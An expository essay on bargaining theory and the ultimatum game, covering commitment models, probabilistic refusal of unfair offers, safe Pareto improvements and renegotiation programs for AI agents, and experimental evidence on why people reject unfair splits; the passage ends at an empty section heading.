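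*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) uses a simpler model in which an attempt to commit has a small cost and succeeds with a fixed probability. An uncommitted player gives way to a committed one, two uncommitted players divide the surplus, and two players with incompatible commitments get nothing. If attempts always succeed, there are three possible outcomes. In two, one player takes the whole surplus, and in the third, conflict is very likely. If attempts sometimes fail and the cost is low enough, the only remaining outcome is that both players try to commit to taking everything.

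For example, suppose there is $10 to divide, and an attempt to commit to a demand costs 10 cents and succeeds 90% of the time. If a player expects the other to try for the whole $10, she can wait and get $5 if that attempt fails, which earns her 50 cents on average. If she also tries for the whole $10, she gets it 9% of the time, when only her attempt succeeds, and gets $5 the 1% of the time when both fail. That earns her 85 cents on average, after the 10-cent cost. Both players therefore try, and 81% of the time they both get nothing. Committing to only half doesn't help, because a player who would settle for half when the other commits to half can get it by waiting, which saves her 10 cents.

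In this model, players can commit only to a fixed share, not to a policy such as the acceptance rule. The rule would make committing to the whole $10 less profitable than asking for $5, but it would deter a demander only if he knew the responder's policy before committing.

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) considers bargainers who can keep making offers but lose value through delay. Each has a small chance of being completely inflexible. A flexible bargainer can pretend to be inflexible, so each holds out, hoping the other will give in. If both demand $6 of the $10, a flexible bargainer expects only $4, the same as they would get by giving in immediately.

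In this model, making a fairer demand can strengthen a bargainer's position. Suppose the responder demands $5 and the demander still wants $6. They are equally patient, and each thinks there is a 1% chance that the other is inflexible. The demander loses more by waiting, because he could have $5 now, while the responder could have only $4. He will keep waiting only if she seems more likely than he is to give in at any moment. As both hold out, he becomes convinced that she is inflexible faster than she becomes convinced that he is. In equilibrium, he gives in immediately about 60% of the time, and her expected payoff rises from $4 to about $4.60.

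As the chance of inflexibility approaches zero, he becomes almost certain to give in at once. Abreu and Gul show that if many kinds of inflexible demands are possible, delay disappears in this limit and equally patient bargainers split the surplus evenly, while a more patient bargainer gets more. This result depends on both sides having the same accurate beliefs about how common inflexible opponents are, but DiGiovanni's argument is about agents who don't share such beliefs.

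### How many demanders have to adapt

A responder can have good reason to use the acceptance rule even if many demanders ignore it. Suppose offers are in whole dollars, and some demanders always ask for $9 while the others make the demand that pays them best. If she accepted every positive offer, she would get $1 from both groups. Under the acceptance rule, she gets $5 from those who adapt and about 55 cents on average from those who don't, so the rule earns her more if more than about 10% of demanders adapt. In Samin's game of Chicken, where refusing is more dangerous, the rule does better than always swerving only if at least about half of the other drivers adapt.

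DiGiovanni's argument therefore shows that the rule can't guarantee fair offers, but not that she should abandon it. A demander who has to guess her policy may demand too much without being very overconfident. Suppose he can demand either $5 or $9, and he knows that she either accepts everything or uses one particular policy for unfair offers. The table shows the probability he must assign to her accepting everything before he would demand $9.

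| Her policy if she doesn't accept everything | Chance that makes demanding $9 worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Acceptance rule with an exponent of 1.01 | More than 0.7% |
| Acceptance rule with an exponent of 2 | More than 36% |
| Refusal of every offer below $5 | More than 56% |

Yudkowsky's small margin therefore can't deter a demander who thinks there is even a 1% chance that she will accept everything.

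Yudkowsky and Samin's argument works only if demanders' expectations follow what responders actually do. This is plausible when demanders can watch many negotiations, read the responder's code or predict her reasoning, and when they can still change their demands afterwards. The critics' argument requires some demanders to commit without this information and then be unable or unwilling to correct the mistake. That is most plausible at a first meeting between agents with very different histories. A responder has the best chance of influencing demanders if she can publish a verifiable policy before they commit, although she can't make them look at it.

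## Recovering value after incompatible demands

Suppose Alice and Bob each commit to demanding $6 of a $10 surplus, and each learns of the other's commitment too late to change their own. Both get nothing. The acceptance rule is meant to discourage such demands in advance, but it can't help two parties who are already committed. The damage from such clashes is reduced by a *safe Pareto improvement*, which leaves all parties at least as well off whatever their original strategies were.

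### Making conflict cheaper without changing the demands

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with an example in which two countries want the same desert. Each country leaves the decision to a representative, who can demand the desert or give it up. Both representatives will bring an army, because having one is always better than not having one. If both demand the desert, they go to war and each country loses 3. If only one does, its country gains 2 and the other gets nothing. If neither does, each country gains 1. The countries don't know whether their representatives will demand the desert.

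The countries can still do better by changing the instructions. Each country tells its representative to leave the army at home and to treat a clash between two unarmed leaders as a loss of 3, although the country gains 1 from it. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one. The representatives now face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, each country now gains 1 instead of losing 3, and the other outcomes stay the same.

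The argument assumes that representatives never choose an option that is always worse than another, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Neither country has to estimate the risk of war or decide who deserves the desert. A responder using the acceptance rule, by contrast, must first decide what is fair. The acceptance rule also works by changing what the demander asks for. Here both sides demand as much as before, so neither gains or loses bargaining power.

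A related idea is the *surrogate goal*. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in 2017. Suppose a woman has an AI agent that negotiates for her, and she makes it care as much about a worthless plate as about her house. A blackmailer who finds the plate slightly cheaper to destroy will threaten the plate. If the agent refuses to pay, she loses the plate and keeps her house. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) points out that a surrogate goal doesn't hurt the blackmailer, unlike a commitment never to give in.

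### How renegotiation programs work

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, apply the idea to agents that bargain through programs that can read each other's code. A *renegotiation program* has two parts. Its default program is the way the agent would otherwise bargain. Its renegotiation function takes the outcome of the defaults and returns one that is at least as good for everybody. The program runs as follows:

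1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both sides ran their defaults.
3. It applies both sides' renegotiation functions to that outcome.
4. If the two functions return the same new outcome, each program plays its part in it. If they return different outcomes, both programs do what their defaults would have done.

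In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni gives an example of two agents negotiating over the values of a successor AI. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. If both functions propose replacing the device with an ordinary struggle for control, the proposals match and the agents still fight, but without the device. If one function proposes an even split instead, the proposals don't match and the second agent triggers the device.

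The agents can therefore disagree about the improvement just as they disagreed about the original deal. To make a match more likely, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program propose a set of outcomes. If the sets overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap, chosen so that no other outcome there is better for both parties. If they don't overlap, the defaults stand. An agent can also make its set depend on the other's, offering an extra outcome only to a party with whom it would otherwise have done worse.

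With such programs, each party can be sure of at least the lowest payoff it gets in any Pareto-efficient outcome. For example, two AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time, and both parties get nothing if they don't. One time is worth 3 to the first party and 1 to the second, another reverses those payoffs, and a third is worth 1 to each. Each party's lowest payoff in an efficient outcome is 1, so each can be sure of at least 1.

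The proof allows both parties to be wrongly confident that the other will give in, but it makes other assumptions about what they believe:

- Each is certain that nobody will punish it for being willing to renegotiate. If renegotiation fails, the other program must treat it as it would have treated its default.
- Each is certain that the other won't withdraw acceptable outcomes because it has added the fallback to its own set. The other side has no obvious reason to do so, since the addition offers it nothing that it could gain at the first party's expense.

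The proof also assumes that parties know each other's payoffs and choose to renegotiate whenever they expect to do equally well either way.

### When both sides demand 60%

Suppose the only efficient outcomes are $6 for Alice and $4 for Bob, the reverse, and lotteries between the two. Alice and Bob each get at least $4 in any efficient outcome, so renegotiation guarantees each of them $4 instead of nothing.

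The guarantee is much weaker if the parties can divide the $10 in any way. Giving one party everything is then also efficient, so the lowest efficient payoff is zero. The guarantee would still protect the parties from a war that left both worse off than if they had received nothing, but not from losing the whole $10.

Alice and Bob can still get $4 each if each accepts any fallback that gives the other no more than $4. Of the outcomes they both accept, $4 each is the best for both. This matches Armstrong's rule, under which each party gets what the other thinks it deserves. Neither does better than it would have by accepting the other's demand in full, so the fallback doesn't reward incompatible demands, though it leaves $2 unused.

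They could split the $2 equally and get $5 each, but then each would have a reason to exaggerate, because demanding an extra dollar would bring in another 50 cents.

They could also bargain again over what is left. If each demands 60% of the remaining $2, another fallback gives them 80 cents each, bringing each person's total to $4.80. A third round raises it to $4.96. But here too, Alice can gain by exaggerating. If she demands 70% in every round and Bob demands 60%, she ends up with about $5.71.

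DiGiovanni and colleagues show that more rounds don't guarantee a significant improvement. If each party expects the other to give way almost completely in the last round, each offers only tiny improvements until then, and they finish barely above the fallback.

### Whether cheaper conflict leads to larger demands

The most serious objection to a fallback is that people may demand more when a clash costs them less. Suppose Alice can always get $4 by giving in. If a clash pays nothing, she would demand $6 only if she were more than two-thirds sure that Bob would give way. If a clash pays her a fallback of $4, demanding $6 never pays less than giving in, so she would demand it if there were any chance that he would give way. If Bob reasons the same way, they clash every time and waste $2. On average, this is worse than having no fallback if they used to clash less than one time in five.

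The research agenda describes two conditions that might prevent this. An agent satisfies *participation independence* if it makes the same demands it would have made if the other party hadn't taken part in the improvement. It satisfies *foreknowledge independence* if it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other party wouldn't take part.

An agent can satisfy the first condition and violate the second. Suppose Alice demands 60% whether or not Bob renegotiates. His taking part doesn't make her more aggressive, so participation independence holds. But she asks for that much because she expects a fallback, and she would have demanded only 50% if she had known that he wouldn't take part. If Bob demands 50% and doesn't renegotiate, they lose everything because of her higher demand.

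When both parties choose their programs independently, renegotiation programs automatically satisfy participation independence. This gives each party a reason to take part, but it doesn't stop both from raising their demands because they expect a fallback. Foreknowledge independence would stop them, although DiGiovanni considers the argument for requiring it less clear.

Bob also has to verify that Alice would have made the same demand if he had refused to renegotiate. He may be able to do this by reading her program, but not if he is bargaining with a person. A surrogate goal might be easier to verify, because he would only have to check that she had changed her agent's goal. The agenda treats this as an open question.

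The proofs also assume that both parties commit at the same time. If Alice can announce her program first, she may influence Bob's choice. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument still holds, but says it needs more checking. Timing may matter even more for surrogate goals. If an agent sets its demands before it adopts the goal, it may demand too much because it has nothing to lose from threats against a plate.

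The assumptions about beliefs have problems too, since a party might bargain harder against anyone known to renegotiate, much as Clippy opted out because it expected Friendly to back down. The set-based program also has a flaw, which the agenda credits Lukas Finnveden with identifying. It offers the fallback to any program of the same type, however aggressive, so the other side has little to lose by pushing harder. Offering the fallback only if the other side doesn't push harder would probably fix this, but DiGiovanni had not formally confirmed it. On July 4, 2026, Macé and colleagues revised their online summary of the result to soften some strong statements about how plausible the assumptions are.

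### Commitments that others can check afterwards

Parties who can't read each other's code may still be able to make promises that others can check. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments whose violation anyone can detect by watching what the parties do. A court could enforce such a promise, or the parties could keep it to protect their reputations.

In their main example, melting ice opens a seaway between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. Instead of acting at once, they agree to play a *token game*. Each writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper. They reveal the papers at the same time, then carry out the lottery they agreed on beforehand for that combination.

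| What they write | Payoffs in the original dispute | Average payoffs after the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both write "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One writes "navy", the other "announcement" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both write "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The lotteries can improve the payoffs because they include outcomes that the countries wouldn't reach on their own. If one country takes the whole seaway without a fight, it gets 8 and the other gets −1. In the second row, the country that wrote "navy" takes the whole seaway two-thirds of the time, and the other country takes it the rest of the time.

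Every payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2, so each country has the same reasons to choose "navy" or "announcement" as before. (The paper prints −5.5 for the last row, but its formula gives −4, which the countries can produce with an even lottery between the original payoffs of 2 and −10.)

This method doesn't work for Alice and Bob. The new payoffs must be a straight-line function of the old ones, and no lottery can improve on $6 and $4 for one party without hurting the other, so Alice's formula must leave both amounts unchanged. The only straight-line function that does this leaves every payoff unchanged, so Alice still gets zero when their demands clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that the same problem occurs in any two-player game where two different default outcomes are already efficient. Their method can help if both players can credibly reveal what they would have done and commit to act on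 it, but that is much harder to verify.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) propose another approach, in which the players sell an outsider a contract tied to the game's outcome. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that if their demands clash, the outsider gets the whole $10. An outsider who thinks a clash is 20% likely would pay up to $2 for this contract in advance. If the outsider pays $2, Alice and Bob each take $1 and keep it whatever happens.

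If the outsider's estimate is right, the two parties still get $10 between them on average, because the outsider's payment makes up for the clashes. The contract adds the same dollar to every outcome, so it gives neither party a reason to demand more. However, if Alice secretly shares the outsider's winnings, she profits from causing a clash, so the outsider has to be independent of both parties.

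### Combining renegotiation with random refusal

A responder could use the acceptance rule as her default program and renegotiate whenever the random draw results in a refusal. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider only programs without randomness, but say the results are straightforward to extend to random ones.

Combining renegotiation with probabilistic rejection can weaken the deterrent against unfair demands, though. Renegotiation is "safe" when the demands stay the same, but the acceptance rule is meant to influence which demand the demander makes. If the demander gets something after a refusal, he has less reason to avoid being refused.

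To keep deterring unfair demands, the responder has to count the demander's fallback payoff after a refusal as r in the general formula (f − r)/(d − r). If he demands $6 and she thinks $5 each is fair, the formula gives (5 − r)/(6 − r).

| Payoffs after a refusal (his, hers) | He expects if she still accepts five times in six | New limit on acceptance | She expects at the new limit |
|---|---|---|---|
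| $0, $0 | $5.00 | 83% | $3.33 |
| $3, $3 | $5.50 | 67% | $3.67 |
| $4, $4 | $5.67 | 50% | $4.00 |
| $5, $4 | $5.83 | 0% | $4.00 |

Any fallback that pays him something makes the unfair demand profitable unless she adjusts her acceptance rate. If she adjusts it, his expected payoff is $5 again, and she does better than she would without renegotiation.

Under Armstrong's rule, shown in the last row, she refuses every demand for $6 and they always use the fallback. He then gets exactly $5, the same as he would get by asking for a fair split, so she still needs a margin to make the higher demand worse for him. With a fallback of $4.90 for him and $4 for her, demanding $6 would cost him 10 cents.

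Surrogate goals fit the acceptance rule better when the demand comes with a threat. The limit on how often the responder can concede depends only on the threatener's gain and his cost of carrying out the threat. In the earlier example where both are 10, the responder concedes up to half the time and expects to lose 55. If the threatener targets the plate instead, at almost the same cost to himself, she can concede almost as often and expects to lose only about 5. His incentives hardly change, but he has to believe she would pay as readily to save the plate as to save her house.

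## How often people reject unfair offers

Economists have studied how people behave in the ultimatum game since the late 1970s, when Werner Güth, a new professor in Cologne, got 1,000 German marks to run experiments. In earlier bargaining experiments, people usually negotiated face to face, so attraction or an old acquaintance could affect the result. Güth and Kocher (2013) recall in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that Güth wanted to avoid this and started with the simplest model he could, a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

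*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reports an experiment in which participants divided sums of 4 to 10 marks. According to Falk's *Experimental and behavioral economics*, seven of the 21 demanders offered exactly half, and the average offer was 37% of the sum. Responders refused two offers, one of them 1.20 marks out of 4. A week later, with experienced players, the average offer fell to 32%, only two demanders offered half, and responders refused five of the 21 offers. With so few pairs, it is hard to say whether responders had become stricter or were just reacting to lower offers.

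Hundreds of experiments followed. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, combined 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries, using only standard games played for real money. Proposers offered an average of 40.4% of the money, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. Across individual results, the average offer ranged from 26% to 58% and the rejection rate from zero to 40%.

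The acceptance rule gives a rejection rate close to that average. If half is fair and every demander offers 40.4%, a responder who accepts as often as the rule allows refuses 16.1% of the time. The match is mostly luck, because the average combines equal splits, which almost everybody accepts, with low offers, which people reject far more often than the rule requires. The difference between the rule and people's behavior shows up only when researchers measure the acceptance rate for each size of offer.

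### Acceptance rates for each offer

The figures that Yudkowsky cites in his article on the rule match those in *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* (Calvillo and Burgeno, 2015). In the paper's second study, 306 students at a Californian university each accepted or rejected 20 offers for dividing $10, four each of $5, $4, $3, $2 and $1. The researchers told the students that the offers came from 20 earlier participants, and said they would pay a randomly chosen subset of the students according to their decisions.

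| Offer | Students accept | Rule's limit | Demander expects from the students | Demander expects at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | 100% | $4.80 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 79% | 83% | $4.74 | $5.00 |
| $3 | 45% | 71% | $3.15 | $5.00 |
| $2 | 27% | 62.5% | $2.16 | $5.00 |
| $1 | 20% | 56% | $1.80 | $5.00 |

The students' response to a $4 offer is close to the rule's. A demander who asks them for an extra dollar loses six cents on average, which is about the size of a sensible margin. They are much harsher on offers below $4. A demander who offers $3 loses $1.65 compared with offering half, when a loss of a few cents would have deterred him. The students also earn less, averaging $1.35 from a $3 offer instead of about $2.14 at the limit.

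Yudkowsky created the margin by raising the limit to a power. The students' response to $4 corresponds to a power of 1.3, and their responses to the lower offers correspond to powers between 2.4 and 2.8. Powers that high can make sense when demanders are unsure what a responder considers fair, or when many other responders are doves.

Yudkowsky suggested more simply that people give the demander about as much, on average, as he tried to give them. A responder who did this exactly would accept $4 two times in three, $3 about 43% of the time, $2 a quarter of the time and $1 about 11% of the time. These rates fit the students' answers to $3 and $2 very well, but the students were more lenient towards $4 and $1.

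How harshly people treat low offers depends heavily on how researchers put the question, though. In Calvillo and Burgeno's first study, 184 students from the same participant pool each saw a single offer of $2, and 54% accepted it. That is twice the rate in the second study and not far below the rule's 62.5%. A demander who offers $2 would expect to earn $4.35 from these students, compared with $2.16 from those in the second study. The paper doesn't test why the two groups differed. Perhaps $2 looks worse next to several offers of $5, or perhaps a refusal seems to matter less when it is one decision out of 20. Either way, the steep curve in the table probably doesn't describe how people respond to a single offer.

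Some groups are also too lenient for the rule to work. The students who scored highest on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures how well people resist a tempting wrong answer, were more likely to accept offers of every size. By Yudkowsky's reading of the paper's graph, they accepted $4 about 92% of the time and $5 about 99% of the time. A demander facing only them would expect $5.52 from offering $4 and $4.95 from offering half, so he would gain by asking for more than half. But test scores explained only about 2% of the variation in students' decisions, so he would struggle to identify such responders in advance.

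### Fixed minimums or random refusals

A smooth acceptance curve for a group doesn't show that anyone in the group randomizes. A group of 100 responders with fixed minimums would produce exactly the acceptance rates in the table if 20 accepted $1 or more, 7 required at least $2, 18 at least $3, 34 at least $4 and 17 at least $5, and the other 4 refused even an equal split.

A demander who offers $4 to a stranger from this group has a 79% chance of a deal, whether every responder randomizes or each has a fixed minimum. The distinction matters once he can recognize the responder, because he can then offer exactly $3 to someone who always accepts $3.

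Calvillo and Burgeno's data can help separate the two explanations, because each student answered four identical offers of each size. If every student had accepted each $3 offer with a probability of 45%, chance alone would have given their individual acceptance rates a standard deviation of about 0.25. If 45% of the students had accepted all four offers and the rest had rejected all four, the standard deviation would have been about 0.50. The paper reports 0.42, which is closer to the second figure.

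The same figures imply how often a student who saw two identical offers gave them different answers.

| Offer | Student's two answers differ | Expected if all students randomized at the group's rate |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 6% | 8% |
| $4 | 10% | 33% |
| $3 | 19% | 50% |
| $2 | 10% | 39% |
| $1 | 4% | 32% |

A student who followed the acceptance rule would have given different answers to two $3 offers about 41% of the time. The actual rate was less than half of that, so most of the curve comes from differences between people. Most students seem to have had something like a fixed minimum, and to have sometimes wavered when an offer was near it. They needn't have wavered deliberately, since a student might lose concentration or feel differently about $3 after a run of $1 offers than after a run of $5 offers.

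This test would not detect a student who followed the rule by drawing one random cut-off at the start and keeping it for all 20 offers, because their answers would look perfectly consistent. Detecting this would require an experiment that brought the same people back on different days, and even then a changed answer could just reflect a change in mood.

Many experiments ask responders to state the lowest offer they will accept before they know what the demander has offered. This is the closest that ordinary experiments come to having people choose a policy in advance. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that rejection rates were about 13 percentage points higher in studies that used this method, after adjusting for the size of the offers. Because the comparison is between different studies, some other difference between them could be responsible. Naming a minimum may also make people think harder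 about fairness. The method can't detect randomization, because a responder who has to name a single number can't say that they would accept $4 only five times in six.

The lowest offers people say they would accept are usually below what similar people offer. *Evolution of Fairness in the Not Quite Ultimatum Game* (Ichinose and Sayama, 2014) reports an earlier experiment with imaginary scenarios in which the average minimum was 37.4% and the average offer was 46.7%. Their own simulation suggests one reason for such a gap. Each of 1,000 simulated players had a typical offer and a typical minimum, but its actual offer and minimum varied randomly around these in each game. Players who earned more left more descendants. Offers rose when there was more randomness, because a player who offered only slightly more than the typical minimum was often refused. Minimums rose only when a refusal was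 very likely to lead to another offer. Ichinose and Sayama don't claim that randomness is the main reason people make fair offers.

How long people wait before answering also affects whether they accept an offer. In *Fast to Forgive, Slow to Retaliate*, Ferguson, Maltby and colleagues (2014) made responders wait between 1 and 15 seconds. Responders were quick to accept a 60:40 split but tended to reject it after a longer delay. They rejected a 90:10 split quickly. The smallest offer a person will accept is therefore not strictly fixed, at least for offers close to half, because it can change within 15 seconds.

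Nearly all of these responders prefer higher offers to lower ones. Güth and Kocher note that a few people reject offers of more than half, which the acceptance rule always accepts. *Why People Reject Advantageous Offers* (2004) examines this behavior in a video experiment in China.

### Larger sums and rival responders

One objection to these experiments is that people who refuse $2 on principle would be less likely to refuse $2,000. Camerer and Thaler (1995), in *Anomalies*, judged the results of the ultimatum game quite robust to changes in the stakes. Oosterbeek and colleagues later found that this was roughly true of offers but not of rejections.

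The sum to be divided ranged from 0.0034% to 17.6% of a country's annual output per person, although half of the experiments used about $10 or less. Going from the smallest sum to the largest lowered the average offer by less than six percentage points. With the offered share held constant, the rejection rate fell by about one percentage point each time the sum grew by 1% of annual output per person. Over the whole range that would be a drop of 18 points, which is more than the average rejection rate, so the straight-line estimate can't hold throughout. But it suggests that rejections become rare when the sums are very large.

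Responders still care a great deal about their share. Raising the offer by one percentage point reduced rejections by about half a point. To get the same effect in the United States by enlarging the sum, an experimenter would have had to add about $86. (The paper's text implies a smaller increase, but this is what its estimates give.)

The acceptance rule sets the same maximum probability of accepting a demand for $6,000 out of $10,000 as for $6 out of $10. People who refuse less often as the sums grow are therefore easier to exploit when more money is at stake. Part of the decline in refusals may be harmless, since a demander may be more afraid of losing a large sum. For example, if his utility is the square root of the money, refusing a 60% demand 9% of the time is enough to deter him, compared with 17% if his utility is proportional to the money.

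People also refuse less often when another responder can accept instead. CORE Econ describes an experiment in which the demander made one offer to two responders, and if both accepted, chance decided which of them got the deal. The average accepted offer was 26%, compared with 43% when there was only one responder. Under the general formula, if one responder is certain to accept, no probability of refusal by the other can make an unfair demand unprofitable, because the demander gets his full demand either way.

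### Differences between societies

Oosterbeek and colleagues found no significant differences between world regions in how much demanders offered, but rejection rates did differ. Adjusted for the offers received, the rejection rate was about 13 percentage points higher in Asia than in the eastern United States, and about 7 points lower in the western United States. The Asian difference is only weakly significant, and rejection rates vary widely within that group, which includes two results from Mongolia with an average rate of 5% and two from Papua New Guinea with a rate of 33.5%.

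Small societies can differ greatly in how often they reject low offers. Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, 21 demanders each divided $160 and offered 26% on average, and responders rejected only about 5% of the offers. If the Machiguenga considered half to be fair, the acceptance rule would have had them refuse a 26% offer about a third of the time. But they may not have thought a quarter was unfair, in which case the rule recommends accepting it. An acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether a responder has a modest standard of fairness or a stricter one that they don't enforce.

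CORE Econ gives rejection rates by offer size for a group of Kenyan farmers and a group of American students. The table converts these to acceptance rates and adds the demander's expected payoff as a percentage of the total.

| Share offered | Rule's limit | Farmers accept | Demander expects from farmers | Students accept | Demander expects from students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
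| 40% | 83% | 96% | 58% | 90% | 54% |
| 30% | 71% | 52% | 36% | 85% | 60% |
| 20% | 62.5% | 10% | 8% | 65% | 52% |
| 10% | 56% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 54% |

(The accompanying text gives slightly different figures for some offers, including 89% for farmers offered 40%. None of them changes which offers beat an equal split.)

These students are exploitable at every offer from 10% to 40%, because a demander can expect to earn more from such an offer than from an equal split. They refuse low offers often enough to lose a good deal of money, but not quite often enough to make those offers unprofitable. The farmers refuse nearly every offer of 20% or less, so demanders can't gain by offering so little. But they almost always accept 40%, as if they had a fairly firm minimum somewhere between 30% and 40%. A fixed cut-off below half gives demanders a reason to find it and offer no more.

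The demanders seem to have found the offer that paid best given how responders behaved. Among the farmers that offer was 40%, and about half of them made it. Among the students it was 30%, which was also their most common offer. This is some evidence that demanders adapt to the responders around them, even when they know only their community's habits and nothing about the individual they face. The fit is far from perfect, since about a fifth of the students offered nothing, which every responder would have refused.

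When researchers ran the same experiment in rural Missouri, people were even more likely than the Kenyan farmers to reject low offers, so the table should not be read as a comparison of Kenya with the United States. Almost every Missouri demander offered half. They may have feared a refusal, or they may have thought half was right. As CORE Econ points out, demanders and responders came from the same population, so the offers alone don't show which.

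## Why people reject unfair offers and disagree about fairness

A responder who refuses $2 may be trying to get better offers later, or she may dislike the offer enough to give up the money. Acceptance rates in the ordinary ultimatum game can't distinguish these motives, because every refusal costs the demander money, whatever the reason for it. The difference matters for the acceptance rule, under which a refusal is justified only by its effect on what demanders ask for. Researchers have proposed three main explanations and tested them by changing the game.

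### Dislike of unequal outcomes

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, assume that many people will give up money to avoid having less than others and, to a smaller extent, to avoid having more. This is called *inequality aversion*. If a person gets x and the other player gets y, her utility is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

Here α measures how much she minds being behind and β how much she minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is never larger than α and is always below 1.

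Suppose her α is 1/3 and the demander offers her $2 of the $10. He would get $6 more than she would, which lowers her utility as much as losing $2. The offer is worth nothing to her, the same as a refusal, so $2 is the least she will accept. In general, she refuses any share below α/(1 + 2α). This threshold is a third when α is 1 and gets closer to half as α rises, but never reaches it.

To fit the experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assume that 30% of people accept anything, 30% insist on at least a quarter of the money, 30% on a third and 10% on four-ninths. A demander could exploit these responders by offering a third of the $10. He would keep $6.67 and succeed 90% of the time, so he would expect $6 instead of the $5 from an equal split.

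The formula implies that each person has a fixed minimum and applies it regardless of how the offer came about. It also implies that she accepts a low offer when refusing wouldn't reduce the gap. In an experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rulliere (1997), several responders competed for one demander's offer. By the fifth and last round, 71% of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero. This fits inequality aversion, since one responder can't prevent an unequal outcome if another accepts. But it fits the acceptance rule equally well, because a refusal wouldn't cost the demander anything.

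The formula fits other results less well. It predicts that nobody refuses half or more, yet responders in Papua New Guinea often did. CORE Econ suggests that some of them may have wanted to avoid the social debt that comes with a large gift. The formula also fits poorly with results from the *dictator game*, in which one player divides the money and the other cannot refuse. It implies that the first player gives either half or nothing, depending on whether β is above or below 0.5. In a 1994 experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, about 20% gave nothing, 20% gave half, and 60% gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt point out that a curved version of the formula would allow this.

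### Response to intentions

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, assumes that people want to help those who are kind to them and hurt those who are unkind. Whether an act is kind depends on what else the person could have done. For example, if one player in a Prisoner's Dilemma is forced to cooperate, the other has no reason to be grateful.

Rabin measures the demander's kindness by comparing what he gives the responder with an "equitable" payoff, halfway between the most and the least he could have given her without wasting money. He then divides the difference by the whole range of what he could have given her. If the demander could have offered anything from $0 to $10, an offer of $2 has a kindness of (2 − 5)/10, or −0.3. If he could have offered at most $2, the equitable payoff is $1 and the same offer has a kindness of +0.5. (Both figures assume that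 he expects her to accept. Rabin designed the theory for games where the players move at the same time, and other economists later extended it to games played in turns.)

The responder's utility is her money plus a term that rises when she repays kindness with kindness or harm with harm. This term has an upper limit, so it matters less as the sums grow. That agrees with the finding that people reject offers less often when more money is at stake.

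### A habit formed where reputation matters

The third explanation is that people learn to refuse low offers in daily life, where others find out, and keep refusing them in the laboratory, where nobody finds out. In the lecture notes *Economics and Psychology*, Gabaix (2004) gives the example of a society with a weak state or none, where people deal with each other constantly and depend on their reputations. Someone there who refuses less than half gives something up now but gains later.

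This explanation comes closest to the acceptance rule, because the habit exists to influence offers. It is also the hardest to test, since a habit can operate even where it does no good, which makes almost any refusal compatible with it. But it does imply that people will sometimes refuse when neither a reputation nor the demander's money is at stake, which we wouldn't expect from the other two explanations.

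### Changing what the demander could have offered

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested whether the alternatives to an offer matter. In each of four games, the demander had two options. One was always to keep 8 and offer 2, and the other differed between games. Responders decided in each game which offers they would accept. The table also shows the kindness of the 8:2 offer on Rabin's measure.

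| Alternative to 8:2 (his share first) | Kindness of offering 8:2 | Responders who refuse 8:2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5:5 | −0.5 | 44% |
| 2:8 | −0.5 | 27% |
| None (both options are 8:2) | 0 | 18% |
| 10:0 | +0.5 | 9% |

If responders cared only about the final division, all four rates would be the same. Rabin's measure gets the order roughly right, but it can't explain why anybody refuses in the last two games, where the demander wasn't unkind.

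The first result fits a policy meant to shape offers. A demander who chooses 8:2 over 5:5 can expect about 4.45, so he would have done better to offer half. The acceptance rule doesn't clearly apply to the second game, where neither division is equal. A responder who followed the rule would accept in the third game, where refusing can't improve the offer, and in the fourth, where refusing could only push the demander towards 10:0. The 18% and 9% who refused in those games lost money without giving demanders a reason to make better offers.

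In another experiment, the same three economists varied the effect of a refusal. When a refusal left both players with nothing, 56% of responders refused 8:2 from a demander who could have offered 5:5. When it only took 2 from each player, leaving 6 and 0, 19% refused. Inequality aversion can't explain the 19%, because the gap between the players was still 6. Deterrence can't explain it either, because a demander who was always refused would still get 6, more than the 5 from an equal split. These responders seem to have wanted to hurt someone who had treated them badly. The other refusals disappeared when refusing no longer narrowed the gap or made the demand unprofitable. Because both changed at once, the experiment can't show whether those refusals came from inequality aversion or deterrence.

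Responders' decisions also depend on what the demander knows. Kagel, Kim and Moser (1996) had people divide 100 chips that were worth three times as much to the demander as to the responder, so splitting the money equally meant giving the responder 75 chips. Responders refused unequal splits of the money much more often if they knew that the demander was aware of the difference. This makes sense under any policy that works by influencing demanders, since a demander who doesn't know what the chips are worth can't aim for an equal split of the money.

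### Offers made by chance

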